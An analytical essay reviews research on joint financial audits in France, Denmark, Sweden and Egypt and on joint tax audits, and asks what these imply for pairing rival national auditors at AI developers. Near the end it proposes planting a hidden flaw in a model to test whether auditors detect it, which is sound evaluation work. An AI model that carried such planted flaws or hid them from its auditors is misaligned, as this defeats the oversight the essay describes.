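French companies may have reported small increases in profit simply because their businesses were growing slowly and steadily. Their sales growth averaged 3.4 percent, compared with 5.1 percent elsewhere, and it varied less. The test did not adjust for sales growth.

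None of these studies can isolate the effect of the second auditor. Every listed French company with consolidated accounts has two, so there are no comparable French companies with one. Researchers have to look abroad, where other rules differ as well. What they measure is a sum:

difference between France and Germany = effect of the second auditor + effect of the six-year term + effect of the French ban on auditors selling other services to their clients + effect of every other national difference

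Data on another thousand French companies would give a more precise total without separating its parts. Matching each French company with a similar German one controls for differences between the companies but not between the countries. Adding more countries helps average out what is peculiar to Germany or Italy, but France's own peculiarities would remain.

The six-year term and the ban on selling other services should both make French auditors more independent, so comparisons with other countries probably overstate the benefit of a second auditor. If French audits are still not clearly better, the second auditor probably doesn't reduce abnormal accruals by much. A change of law within one country gives a fairer test, which is why researchers have paid so much attention to Denmark's repeal of its two-auditor rule.

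### Which pairs do better

Comparing French companies with each other avoids the problem of national differences. It can show whether some pairs of auditors do better than others, though it can't measure the value of having a second auditor. About half of the French companies in the blue-chip study had two Big Four auditors, and the rest had one Big Four firm and one smaller firm.

The results conflict. Francis and co-authors (2009) found that companies with two Big Four auditors had smaller abnormal accruals of the kind that inflate profit. Lobo and co-authors (2017) studied impairment tests, in which a company checks whether its assets are still worth the amount recorded in its accounts. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that Lobo's team found better audits when a Big Four firm worked with a smaller one, which is the opposite of what the model of unequal partners predicts.

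An earlier version of Lobo and co-authors' paper offers an explanation from game theory. Two Big Four auditors share the reputational damage if a company discloses too little about its impairment tests, so neither has enough reason to demand more disclosure. A smaller partner might disturb this arrangement, as Salustro Reydel did at Vivendi.

In the blue-chip study, however, mixed pairs did slightly worse on the test of small profit increases. Compared with companies outside France, the odds of a small increase were about 2.8 times as high for companies with mixed pairs and 2.0 times as high for those with two Big Four firms, although the margins of error overlap. Companies also choose their auditors, and those that hire two Big Four firms may differ from the others in ways that affect their accounts. The best pairing seems to depend on the measure, so an AI regulator can't use French data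 to decide whether to insist on two auditors of equal standing.

### The dispute over balance

A second auditor who does little work is not much of a check on the first. Since 2007 a French professional standard, NEP 100, has required joint auditors to divide the work in a balanced way. The standard gives no percentages, so H3C published examples the same year. It considered a 75/25 split too uneven for the auditor with the smaller share to do its job properly, while a 53/47 split appeared to meet the standard.

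In 2012 H3C added a rule of thumb that presumes a split within 60/40 is balanced and one beyond 70/30 is not. Auditors can try to justify a split between 70/30 and 90/10, for example by pointing to their staff's experience, but the rule never allows 90/10.

Large companies have often divided the work unevenly between their two auditors. David and Mhirsi cite figures from the financial markets regulator showing that PwC received 83 percent of the fees for auditing the parent company of the insurer AXA, and 75 percent at Peugeot's. Mazars received the rest in both cases. Some partners at smaller firms were happy with such arrangements. One said that 5 percent of the work would be enough, because it would come with the right to look at everything the other auditor had done. An auditor with so small a share is badly placed to contest the rest of the audit, though it may be a good way to learn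 about a large company. H3C says that the vast majority of joint audits are now balanced.

Haak and colleagues' *Joint Audits* (2018) linked even splits between the two auditors to worse and more expensive audits, which raises the question of whether balance is worth having. The study used more than 450 observations of mostly large French companies. It measured audit quality by abnormal accruals and by signs that companies had rounded up their profits, for example from €19.9 million to €20 million. To detect rounding, it compared the digits in reported profits with their expected frequencies.

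The result fits the theory of free-riding between unequal auditors. Haak and colleagues also suggest that a balanced pair has more trouble communicating and coordinating. They point out that a very uneven joint audit resembles a single audit. If so, their result is indirect evidence that one main auditor would do at least as well as two equal ones.

But the result is shaky because the researchers did not know how many hours each auditor worked and used the split of fees instead. David and Mhirsi's interviewees said that the Big Four charge about 30 percent more per hour than smaller firms. At that rate, a Big Four firm that worked the same hours as a smaller one would receive about 57 percent of the fees. An error of that size could make it hard to tell a 50/50 split of the work from a 60/40 one, but it would not make a 90/10 split look balanced.

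A bigger worry is selection, because companies with complicated accounts may want two strong auditors who share the work, and such accounts are both expensive to audit and easy to get wrong. The fee analysis follows the same companies over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between them. The rounding test compares one group of companies with another, so it doesn't control for those differences. An earlier French study by Gonthier-Besacier and Schatt found that balance made no difference to fees.

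The part of the French standard that probably makes sense for AI audits is the requirement that each auditor do enough work to form an opinion on the whole company. The two auditors wouldn't have to work equal hours. An experienced American evaluator could do most of the testing while a Chinese one checked the American's evidence and ran some tests of its own.

### What a joint audit costs, and who benefits

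Estimates of the extra cost vary a great deal, and they tend to follow the interests of whoever makes them.

| Source of the estimate | Extra cost compared with a single audit |
| --- | --- |
| Forvis Mazars | 2.5–5% |
| Audit firms questioned by Dijkgraaf and colleagues | 5–20% |
| Regulators outside France | 10–15% |
| Sources cited by H3C | 10–30% |
| Audited companies | 20–40%, some say 50% |

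Forvis Mazars, as Mazars is now called, has more to gain from joint audits than any other firm. Its *Joint Audit: The Facts* says that coordination accounts for 10 to 15 percent of the cost of auditing a large group, and that a joint audit adds between a quarter and a third to coordination time. Multiplying these gives the firm's low estimate of 2.5 to 5 percent in extra cost, which it tested on only two large French groups. The firm also says that auditors usually absorb the extra cost, which is hard to reconcile with the higher fees that researchers have found in France. The figures from audited companies are not much more reliable, since Dijkgraaf and colleagues managed to interview only a handful of them.

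The firm also claims that joint audits improve quality, because two auditors compare notes and can challenge management more strongly together. That is plausible. Deloitte, which audits the Dutch airline KLM jointly with another firm, told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that the pair has a stronger position in discussions with the company, although it saw more disadvantages than advantages overall. Mazars itself has conceded that academic studies of joint audits are inconclusive.

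Most Big Four firms in France say that joint audits lower quality, while most mid-sized firms say the opposite. A partner at PwC France told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that the second pair of eyes is "somewhat of a myth", since large firms already have internal reviews. The partner also said that companies may be tempted to shop for opinions between their two auditors. In South Africa, where large banks must have joint auditors, the Big Four view joint audits more favourably. They have a larger share of the market in banking than in other sectors, so self-interest could explain their views in both countries.

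The French rule seems to have helped Mazars. According to Audit Analytics' *Who Audits Public Companies*, the firm had 14 percent of French audit engagements in 2020, behind Deloitte and EY but ahead of PwC and KPMG. Forvis Mazars' *The Benefits of Joint Audit* calls joint audits the only proven way to bring new firms into the market for auditing large multinationals. France's history gives limited support to this claim. Piot's *Concentration et compétitivité du marché de l’audit en France* (2008) found that the number of audit firms with significant weight in the French market fell from eight to five between 1997 and 2003, even though the two-auditor rule was in force throughout. Dijkgraaf and colleagues conclude that the rule probably saved only Mazars as a major player.

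### Britain considers copying France

In 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed that most large companies should have joint auditors, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. The Big Four audited all of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, and 97 percent of the wider FTSE 350, according to Mazars' *New report by French regulator confirms CMA recommendations on Joint Audit*. The CMA wanted smaller firms to gain experience on big audits so that companies would have more choice and the market could survive the collapse of one of the four. It expected this to take at least five years and to raise fees. It also expected the added competition to improve audits in the long run.

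Javed Siddiqui, an accounting researcher, argued that there was very little evidence from studies that joint audits improve quality, but plenty that they cost more. Donald Brydon, who led an independent review of British auditing the same year, refused to consider joint audits as a way to raise quality because the data were missing. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, pointed out that the Big Four still earned 85 percent of the fees from France's largest listed companies, and that Denmark, Sweden and Canada had moved away from compulsory joint audits.

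The CMA's requirement for a smaller firm was meant to prevent companies from hiring two of the Big Four. Guo and co-authors (2017) modelled the effect of introducing joint audits in a country with single audits. In their model, requiring a smaller firm in every pair increased smaller firms' market share only slightly more than requiring joint audits alone. Also requiring an equal split of the work helped smaller firms less than requiring joint audits alone, because large companies did not trust them with half of the audit and hired two Big Four firms instead. A government that wants to build up new auditors may have to accept that they start with a small share of the work.

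The British government rejected joint audits in 2021 and proposed "managed shared audits" instead. A FTSE 350 company would invite a smaller firm to bid for the audit of one or more subsidiaries. The group auditor, usually a Big Four firm, would review that work and would be the only one to sign the opinion on the whole group. The government's main reason was that the smaller firm would be liable only for its own part of the audit, which would make it easier for the firm to grow. The government did not expect the change to improve audit quality.

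A shared AI audit might let a Chinese auditor examine one part of an American company's work, such as its tests for help with biological weapons, while an American auditor signed the overall report. This would be cheaper than a joint audit and expose fewer secrets. But the Chinese auditor would not assess the company's security or its unreleased models, so the Chinese government would have to trust the American auditor on both.

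## Denmark, Sweden and Egypt: joint audits dropped, chosen or shared with the state

Denmark required listed and state-owned companies to have two independent auditors until the end of 2004. Most sources date the rule to 1930, including *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, an overview from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). H3C says joint audits began in the 1930s after financial scandals, but the law did not require them for listed companies until 1973. After the repeal, companies could keep both auditors or drop one, so researchers could observe the same companies with two auditors and then with one.

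### Denmark's "lunch auditors"

Danish law did not specify how the two auditors should share the work. A note adopted in 1995 recommended that both take part in planning, testing, reviewing and reporting, but it set no minimum share. Thinggaard and Kiertzner studied companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange in 2002 and found that one of the two audit firms often billed more than 80 percent of the fee. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, one firm did at least 80 percent of the audit at half of the companies.

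Danes used the term "lunch auditor" for a firm in a joint audit that only attended a few meetings, read the audit plan and the summary, and signed the report. H3C says such extreme cases were apparently not widespread, but the term became associated with joint audits in general.

In 2001, after a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament voted to stop requiring joint audits, starting in 2005. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues give two reasons for the repeal: audits cost more than necessary, and legislators assumed that a single auditor would get a better view of the company as a whole. Both objections make sense if the second auditor does very little, but they are weaker if both auditors do substantial work.

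A law that required only a Chinese auditor's signature on an American company's AI audit could also produce a second auditor who does little of the work, though probably for a different reason. The Danish second auditor had little incentive to do more. A Chinese auditor might want to do much more, but the company or the American government could restrict it to meetings and summaries.

### What changed after the repeal

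Danish companies quickly dropped their second auditors. H3C reports that the share of listed companies with a single auditor rose from 68 percent in 2005 to 82 percent in 2007 and 98 percent in 2019. A voluntary scheme for pairing AI auditors might not last long either, unless developers gained something from having a second auditor that Danish companies did not.

The repeal provides better evidence than a comparison of France with Germany, because Denmark's courts, tax rules and business habits were much the same in 2004 and 2006. What researchers measure is:

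change at a company = effect of losing the second auditor + effect of everything else that changed in those years

Companies that kept both auditors help to estimate the last term. Suppose fees fell by 12 percent at companies that dropped an auditor and by 3 percent at companies that didn't. Dropping an auditor would then have cut fees by about 9 percentage points, provided that fees in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

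Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that companies with two auditors paid 10 to 25 percent higher audit fees than companies with one. The gap was present in the first two years after Denmark repealed its joint audit requirement and faded after three. There was no significant difference in abnormal accruals or in a test of whether companies' profits just reached a benchmark.

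Even the difference in fees may partly reflect how charges were classified. An earlier version of the study found no effect on total fees, which include payments for other services such as tax advice. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues think some charges probably moved between audit fees and fees for other services.

Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found that companies that switched from two auditors to one paid less only in the short term, and only if one of the two had been dominant. They conclude that the discounts do not seem to reflect lasting gains in efficiency. An audit firm might, for example, cut its price to become the sole auditor and raise it later. But Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe an earlier 2011 version as finding the opposite, with discounts mainly at companies where both auditors had done a significant share of the work. Either the result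 changed between drafts, which would not be surprising with so few Danish companies to study, or the reviewers misread it.

Another paper by Holm and Thinggaard, published in 2016, covers fees from 2005 to 2008. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that it found no general difference in cost between two auditors and one big firm. But a big firm paired with a small one cost more than the big firm alone when the small firm received less than a quarter of the fee. Holm and Thinggaard suggest that the small firm's free-riding may have made extra work for the big one.

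Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, studied the effect on audit quality by surveying Danish chief financial officers and analysing abnormal accruals in the year of the repeal and the two years after it. Most of the officers thought that one Big Four firm provided the same quality as a joint audit with one or two Big Four firms. The officers are not neutral judges, since they prepare the accounts that auditors check, but the accruals also showed no difference in quality.

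Researchers detected no harm from dropping the second auditor, but they might have missed some because many of the second auditors had done so little. If an active second auditor reduced abnormal accruals by 10 percent, but half of the second auditors were passive and had no effect, the average reduction would be only 5 percent. Researchers studying a small stock market could easily miss an effect of that size.

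The timing of the repeal also makes its effect hard to isolate. Parliament passed it more than three years before it took effect, so some second auditors may have stopped trying while the old rule was still in force. Many Danish companies also adopted international accounting standards at about the time of the repeal, which changed how they calculated profit, and the financial crisis followed in 2008. Companies that kept both auditors went through the same events, but they are an imperfect comparison because they had chosen to keep both, and very few of them were left by the end of the decade.

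Kuwait has also abolished compulsory joint audits. *Abolition of mandated joint‐audit requirements* compares how long Kuwaiti companies' audit reports took before and after the change, and finds only mixed support for the idea that the earlier combination of auditors made a difference. Reporting time is weak evidence of audit quality, since a report can be late because the auditor was careful or because the auditor was disorganised.

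### Swedish companies that chose two auditors

Sweden is the main source of evidence in favour of joint audits. It used to require them at banks and insurers and let other companies choose. Zerni and co-authors (2012) compared companies that had one auditor with companies that had chosen two, using data from 2001 to 2007. Those with two had lower abnormal accruals and more conservative accounts, meaning they reported bad news more quickly than good. They also had better credit ratings and a lower forecast risk of insolvency. They paid the highest audit fees, followed by companies with one Big Four auditor, then those with one smaller auditor.

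These results can't show that the second auditor caused the improvement, because well-run companies may be more likely to hire one. They have less to fear from another inspection and more to gain from advertising their good accounts. Suppose that there are 100 well-run companies with abnormal accruals of 0.04 and 100 badly run ones with 0.08, and that a second auditor has no effect on either group. If 30 of the well-run companies and 10 of the badly run ones hire two auditors, the averages are:

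| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Average abnormal accruals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two auditors | 30 | 10 | 0.050 |
| One auditor | 70 | 90 | 0.0625 |

Companies with two auditors appear to have 20 percent lower abnormal accruals, even though the second auditor did nothing. Researchers can adjust for size, debt and profitability, but they have no measure of managers' honesty. Selection can also hide a real benefit if troubled companies hire a second auditor to reassure their lenders.

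The same problem affects cost estimates. Dijkgraaf and colleagues cite a European study by Willekens and co-authors, in which non-financial companies with joint auditors paid 53 percent more for their audits than those with a single auditor, and financial companies paid 162 percent more. Doing an entire audit twice should add only about 100 percent. The financial companies with two auditors were therefore probably harder to audit in ways the researchers' adjustments did not capture.

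A 2012 paper by Zerni's team found that joint audits in Sweden cost more. Ittonen and Peni (2012), which used data from Denmark, Finland and Sweden, is often set against it. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues say that Ittonen and Peni found lower fees for voluntary joint audits, but Velte (2017), in *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?*, lists their study as finding no effect. The study is titled *Auditor's gender and audit fees*, so joint auditing was presumably a side issue. Velte also lists an earlier paper by Zerni and co-authors, on Sweden from 2000 to 2006, as finding no effect on fees. The Swedish evidence that joint audits cost more is therefore less solid than the team's 2012 paper alone would suggest.

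The first AI developer to invite a foreign auditor would be self-selected, like the Swedish companies that chose joint audits. A developer with a serious problem to hide is the least likely to volunteer, so a clean record among volunteers would be weak evidence of what a compulsory second auditor would achieve at other developers.

Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues note that Swedish law also lets the financial supervisor appoint an auditor to work jointly with the one a bank already has, so the bank doesn't have sole control over who audits it. A government could do the same at an AI company.

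### Egypt's state auditor

In Egypt, the second auditor is sometimes the state. *Multiple audit mechanism, audit quality and cost of debt*, by El-Dyasty and Elamer, covers 217 non-financial listed companies from 2009 to 2019, with 1,699 yearly observations. About 14 percent of the observations were joint audits, 15 percent were what the researchers call dual audits, and the rest had a single auditor.

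In the dual audits, one auditor is the Accountability State Authority (ASA), a government body that works directly under Egypt's president. The ASA must audit any company in which the state owns at least 25 percent. The company may also hire a private firm, and the two auditors work separately and issue separate reports. Both examine the same accounts, so this is closer to auditing the company twice than to splitting one audit between two auditors. The private firm checks whether the accounts follow accounting standards, while the ASA also judges managers' decisions and whether the company has obeyed the law.

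The table shows how abnormal accruals, as a fraction of total assets, differed from those of companies with a single auditor, after adjustments for size, debt, profitability and other characteristics. The first measure is based on working capital, and the second estimates normal accruals from sales, fixed assets and profitability. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Joint audit | Dual audit |
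| --- | --- | --- |
| First measure, all companies | −0.001 | +0.025* |
| Accruals that raised profit | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| Accruals that lowered profit | 0.000 | +0.046* |
| Second measure, all companies | +0.005 | +0.002 |
| Accruals that raised profit | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| Accruals that lowered profit | +0.003 | +0.018* |

Joint audits made no detectable difference on either measure. Dual audits look worse on the first measure by 0.025, about a fifth of the sample average of 0.12, but there is no overall gap on the second. On both measures, when accruals lowered profit, companies with dual audits reported lower profits than the models predicted.

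El-Dyasty and Elamer interpret this partly as lower audit quality and partly as caution by auditors who fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Understated profit misleads investors, but most people would worry more about overstated profit, on which dual audits had no detectable effect.

State ownership could also explain the result. Only companies at least a quarter owned by the state can have this kind of dual audit, and the researchers did not adjust for the state's share. Managers of such companies may have their own reasons to report modest profits. The companies also decide whether to add a private auditor, so the selection problem from Sweden applies here too.

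Egypt's results on borrowing costs are hard to reconcile with Sweden's. Egyptian companies with joint auditors paid about 1.6 percentage points more interest as a share of their debt, in a sample where the average was 2 percent. Dual audits made no difference overall, but went with lower interest among companies with high abnormal accruals. Swedish companies with two auditors had better credit ratings. El-Dyasty and Elamer also cite a study of the Gulf states in which joint audits went with cheaper debt. Perhaps Swedish companies hire a second auditor because they are financially sound, and Egyptian companies do so because lenders already doubt them.

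Other countries offer a little evidence for separate reports. From 2001 to 2010, China required some companies to prepare one set of accounts under Chinese standards and another under international ones, with a different auditor for each. According to El-Dyasty and Elamer, Lin and co-authors found that these dual audits may have restrained companies trying to inflate their profits, but not others. Alanezi and co-authors found that Kuwaiti financial institutions whose auditors worked separately complied better with international disclosure rules than those with joint auditors. Free-riding could explain the Kuwaiti result. Neither study compared auditors from rival countries.

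The ASA's habits show what can happen when an auditor answers to a government. It most often issues a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for stated problems, and its reports contain long lists of remarks about problems both important and minor. Officials use these reports to decide which managers to hire and dismiss. An auditor like this is hard for a company to win over, but its warnings may carry little information. If it qualified its opinion on every unsound company and on 80 percent of sound ones, a qualified opinion would multiply the odds that a company was unsound by only 1.25.

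Some Egyptian companies respond by hiring a private auditor to present them more favorably. The private report usually accompanies the published accounts, while the ASA's goes separately to the stock exchange and the government. Investors and officials can therefore each rely on the auditor they prefer. If American and Chinese auditors issued separate reports on an AI company, each government might also rely on the report it preferred.

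The ASA has a reason for restraint that a Chinese auditor in San Francisco would lack, because the Egyptian government owns part of the audited companies and loses money if they fail.

### What the literature reviews conclude

In 2013, Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited evidence that joint audits improve quality and somewhat more evidence that they raise costs. Dijkgraaf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They gave more weight to studies in influential journals and found that the vast majority showed no effect on quality. The two exceptions were the Swedish study and an Egyptian one by El Assy that covered only 32 companies.

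Velte's review is more favourable. He counted the significant results for and against, without regard to their size, and concluded that most studies show a positive effect. By his count, eight studies of audit quality found a positive effect and three found none.

Three of the eight studies, from France and Kuwait, compare different pairs of joint auditors, so they can't show whether two auditors are better than one. A fourth, by Ittonen and Trønnes, is about two partners from the same firm. The other four are the Swedish study, El Assy's, a study of small and medium-sized unlisted Italian companies that chose joint audits, and an experiment by Baldauf and Steckel with 35 auditors in Austria and Germany. In that experiment, auditors working jointly were more accurate and agreed more often. This contrasts with the Dutch experiment, in which joint auditors were the least sceptical, but both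 experiments were small.

Newer research has not settled the matter. In a 2022 comparison of France and Denmark, summarised by H3C, Jemaa, Jeppesen and Mhirsi conclude that compulsory joint audits alone can't ensure that auditors detect major fraud, but can help if the auditors are good, differ from each other and both take a real part. *Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) covers 347 companies in France and Morocco. In France, it finds no significant relationship between how the auditors divided the work and audit quality.

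The reviews give an AI regulator little reason to expect that adding a second auditor will alone improve quality. None of the academic experts Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted recommended making joint audits compulsory as a general rule. They thought it depended on circumstances, such as whether a sector's risks were high. They also thought joint audits might increase outsiders' confidence without improving the technical work, which would be bad if that confidence were misplaced.

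### How much abnormal accruals can show

Most of the findings of "no effect" rest on abnormal accruals, which can be high for innocent reasons. A shop that builds up €5 million of extra stock before a busy season will have abnormal accruals of €5 million under the working-capital formula, even if its accounts are perfect. In the Egyptian study, all the factors, including the auditors, explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the working-capital measure. With so much unexplained variation, researchers would notice only a fairly large improvement.

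Abnormal accruals also depend on both the company's behaviour and the auditor's. An honest company can have low abnormal accruals even if its auditor is lazy, and a good auditor with a dishonest client may correct most, but not all, of the misstatements. Some manipulation does not affect accruals. For example, managers can raise this year's profit by postponing research or maintenance, and the accounts will still be accurate.

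Researchers use abnormal accruals because they can calculate them for almost any listed company. More direct signs of a bad audit, such as a company having to correct its published accounts, were too rare in Denmark to support a statistical study. But a frontier AI audit is mainly meant to catch rare failures. Two auditors could be more likely than one to expose an enormous lie, as Salustro Reydel's objection at Vivendi suggests, even if average accruals stayed the same. The studies of Denmark and Egypt would almost certainly miss this effect.

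AI auditing may allow a better test than accounting, where researchers can't plant a fraud in a listed company and have had to rely on accruals. A developer could train a hidden flaw into a model, give the model to single auditors and to pairs, and count how often each found the flaw and reported it.

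## Tax audits run by two governments

Unlike two accounting firms, two tax authorities that audit the same company compete for its profits. Suppose a German company owns a patent and its Irish subsidiary pays a royalty to use it. A low royalty leaves more of the profit in Ireland, where the tax rate is lower. If German officials decide that the royalty should have been €10 million higher and Irish officials disagree, both countries will tax the same €10 million.

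Governments usually deal with double taxation after it happens, through slow negotiations called mutual agreement procedures. *An Economic Analysis of Joint Tax Audits*, by Dyck and colleagues, gives figures showing that these procedures took about 29 to 32 months on average in the middle third of countries. In a joint tax audit, officials from both countries examine the company together and try to agree before a dispute starts. Both governments want the revenue, so joint tax audits are closer to pairing rivals than anything in company auditing is, although most of the countries involved are allies.

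### From proposal to common assessment

The Council of the European Union's *Directive 2021/514* (2021), usually called DAC7, provides the legal basis for joint tax audits in the EU. It added Article 12a to the existing directive on cooperation between tax authorities. Before that, lawyers disagreed about what powers visiting inspectors had and which procedural law applied to them, according to Kluwer Tax Blog's *Joint audits under the new DAC 7* (2021). Elsewhere, two countries need a bilateral agreement that allows joint audits, and three or more need a multilateral one, according to the British tax authority's guidance, HMRC's *Exchange of Information*.

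A joint audit starts when one tax authority asks another to take part. The Kluwer article explains that an EU authority must reply within 60 days and needs justified grounds to refuse. The European Commission had proposed letting companies make formal requests too, but the final directive left this out. A company can still ask its own tax office informally, but the company has no standard legal right to reject a joint audit.

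Once both authorities agree, their central liaison offices coordinate the work, and officials from one country may travel to the other. The Tax Adviser (2014) describes how this works in theory. Both authorities send the company their requests for information at the same time, each under its own law, and then analyse the answers together. At least one member of each team has delegated authority under the tax treaty, to guard against unauthorised disclosure.

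The authorities then try to agree on the facts and the tax that follows from them, and they write a joint final report. In *Cross-border audit cooperation in joint audits and simultaneous controls*, Germany's federal tax office (the Bundeszentralamt für Steuern) calls this attempt to reach agreement the central element of a joint audit. The office also describes a looser arrangement, the simultaneous control, in which each authority investigates on its own territory and sends the other its findings, but they don't have to agree on anything. It suggests this when the other country can't or won't do a joint audit but exchanging information could still reduce the risk of double taxation.

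### 232 joint audits

By 2020 there had been 232 joint audits worldwide, and Germany had started 113 of them, according to Braun and co-authors' 2020 article on the German experience, which Dyck and colleagues cite. Braun and co-authors write that the tax authorities resolved almost all of their cases and avoided double taxation.

That is an impressive record for governments with opposing interests, but the cases were not a random sample. Both authorities had agreed to take part, and they presumably chose cases they expected to settle. Resolving a case also means only that the two sides agreed. They may have divided the income badly, or settled on a figure halfway between their claims to finish the case.

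The OECD's *Joint Audit 2019* presents joint audits as a way to reduce administrative burdens and give companies more certainty about their tax. But Dyck and colleagues, citing the same report, say that a joint audit typically takes more administrative resources than a national one. Only a small pool of specialised auditors can do the work, and they have to cope with different languages, procedures and audit standards. The OECD also found that it is usually too late to cooperate once each country has begun its own detailed audit. According to early accounts, joint audits save time compared with settling a dispute afterwards, though Dyck and colleagues don't give the average length of a joint audit. Form and Oestreicher, two German researchers, concluded in 2021 that joint audits were not yet suitable for mass use.

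EU countries have been able to use the new rules since 2024, but there is still little evidence about their effects. The European Commission's *Fiscalis programme Annual Progress Report 2025* (2026), on the EU programme that funds cooperation between tax authorities, counts 70 active "multilateral controls" in 2025, with 714 participants. These include simultaneous controls and VAT audits, so the number of joint audits of company profits is probably much lower. The Commission also reports that all forms of cooperation together led authorities to adjust taxable income and profits by more than €3.2 billion, based on 2024 figures, but it does not say how much of this came from joint audits.

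The European Commission's *evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) doesn't help much because it covers 2018 to 2023. It criticizes governments for failing to monitor or publish what they achieve with the tax data they exchange. In June 2026 the Commission proposed rewriting the directive, and ATOZ (2026), a tax adviser, says the new version would strengthen joint audits.

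### The choice to consent

With so little data, the best guide to how opposed authorities behave is the model by Dyck and colleagues. It has five players: a multinational, and a tax authority and a national auditor in each of two countries, one with high taxes and one with low taxes. The multinational has some income that it could report in either country. Before it chooses, it knows whether both countries would assign the income to the high-tax country, both would assign it to the low-tax country, or each would claim it.

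Both authorities see the report and decide, at the same time, whether they want a joint audit. If both do, each pays a coordination cost, they learn the truth, and they split any income that both claim, evenly on average. If either refuses, the national auditors decide separately whether to investigate. An auditor gets a reward for finding income that the company has shifted out of the country, but each investigation takes effort. If an investigation leads both countries to tax the same income, the dispute procedure that follows costs both authorities money and may not remove all the double taxation.

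Suppose the company has reported €10 million of income in the low-tax country, and both countries would claim it. The low-tax authority gains from a joint audit only if

*k* × *t* − *t*/2 > *K*

where *t* is its tax on the income, *k* is the cost of a dispute as a fraction of that tax, and *K* is the cost of coordinating with the other authority. It avoids the dispute but gives up half the tax. This version assumes that the high-tax country's auditor would certainly investigate if there were no joint audit. In the table, the tax rates are 15 and 30 percent, *k* is 0.6 and *K* is €0.3 million. The numbers are invented.

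| Effect of a joint audit | Low-tax country | High-tax country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispute costs avoided | +€0.9 million | +€1.8 million |
| Change in tax revenue | −€0.75 million | +€1.5 million |
| Coordination cost | −€0.3 million | −€0.3 million |
| Net effect | −€0.15 million | +€3.0 million |

The two countries together would gain €2.85 million, but the low-tax country would lose a little, so it refuses the joint audit. A joint audit would save the authorities money overall whenever a dispute costs more than about 13 percent of the tax at stake, but the low-tax authority agrees only when a dispute costs more than 70 percent. A tax haven that charges no tax would never agree, because in the model a dispute costs it nothing.

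Both authorities must consent to a joint audit, so either can veto it, and neither considers what its veto costs the other. Dyck and colleagues suggest that the high-tax authority should pay part of the low-tax authority's coordination costs. In the example, if it paid all €0.3 million, the low-tax country would be €0.15 million better off and the high-tax country would still be €2.7 million better off.

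The low-tax country has so much to lose partly because Dyck and colleagues assume that the dispute procedure favours the country where the company first reported the income. The table shows the extreme case, in which the low-tax country ends up with all of it. If disputes also ended in an even split, the low-tax country would give up no revenue by agreeing to a joint audit and gain €0.6 million. Refusing should also be harder in the EU than in the model, because the EU requires justified grounds, though an unwilling authority can probably find some.

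### Why free-riding is less of a problem

Dyck and colleagues write that incentives to free-ride are "muted" in joint tax audits, unlike in the accounting models where two firms share one loss. They present this as a feature of tax audits but don't derive it. In their model, a joint audit always reveals the truth at a fixed cost, so neither side can free-ride by putting in less effort.

A German official who neglects a case can't count on an Irish colleague to find evidence that more of the profit belongs in Germany, because the Irish official would rather not find it. In the earlier example, two auditors each stood to bear the whole loss from a missed flaw. If neither could hope for the other's help, each one's chance of finding the flaw would rise from 0.375 to 0.6.

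This applies only to questions the two sides disagree on. If a company has hidden profits from both countries, and both would get a share of the tax once either found them, each official again has a reason to let the other search. Dyck and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the company reports its total income correctly and can only misreport where it belongs. The prediction that opposed interests reduce free-riding is therefore plausible for disputes over which country gets the money, but it is little help in predicting how hard officials will search for something both sides want found.

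### How the company responds

When arbitration or some other procedure reliably removes double taxation, every joint audit in the model saves more than it costs, and the only problem is that too few take place. The results are less favorable when double taxation is likely to remain. Dyck and colleagues think this is the case for many transactions between European countries and China or India, which reject mandatory binding arbitration in their tax treaties.

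A company in this position would like a joint audit because it would then pay tax on the contested income only once. In one equilibrium of the model (a set of choices that no player would want to change alone), the company reports all contested income in the high-tax country, where it expects the two authorities to audit the report jointly. Its reports in the low-tax country then include no contested income, so the high-tax country's auditor has less reason to check them. The company takes advantage by moving more income that clearly belongs in the high-tax country to the low-tax one.

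The table below compares this equilibrium with one that has only national audits. The tax rates are 30 and 25 percent, a joint audit of €100 of income costs each authority €7, and a dispute leaves 90 percent of the second tax in place. These values and the auditors' incentives come from one of the paper's illustrations. The table also assumes that there is a 40 percent chance that both countries claim the income, and that a dispute costs each authority as much as the tax it charges on that income.

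| For each €100 of income | National audits only | With joint audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's expected tax if both countries claim the income | €34.6 | €27.5 |
| Chance that the company misreports income clearly belonging to the high-tax country | 33% | 67% |
| Authorities' expected spending on disputes and coordination | €5.4 | €7.0 |

The authorities spend more with joint audits even though both have agreed to them. When there are only national audits, the auditors let many disputable reports pass, so most potential disputes never start. In the equilibrium with joint audits, the authorities jointly audit every report filed in the high-tax country, including the one-fifth that nobody would have contested. Each authority agrees because, given how the company now reports, the low-tax country's auditor would otherwise investigate every time and start a dispute.

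The company saves €7.1 in tax on each €100 of contested income, so it has an incentive to lobby for joint audits. Dyck and colleagues conclude that joint audits tend to be least efficient when companies are most likely to promote them. They suggest making the company pay part of the coordination costs.

Both equilibria are possible with these numbers, and the model doesn't determine which would occur. No one has shown that real companies respond this way. Dyck and colleagues suggest using the introduction of DAC7 to study whether joint audits shorten cross-border cases or reduce the number of mutual agreement procedures.

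### What carries over to AI

Like the officials in a joint tax audit, American and Chinese auditors at an AI company would answer to governments with opposing interests, need both governments' consent, and try to agree on one set of findings. The record of joint tax audits suggests that such agreement is possible, at least between governments that trust each other's courts and have agreed to cooperate.

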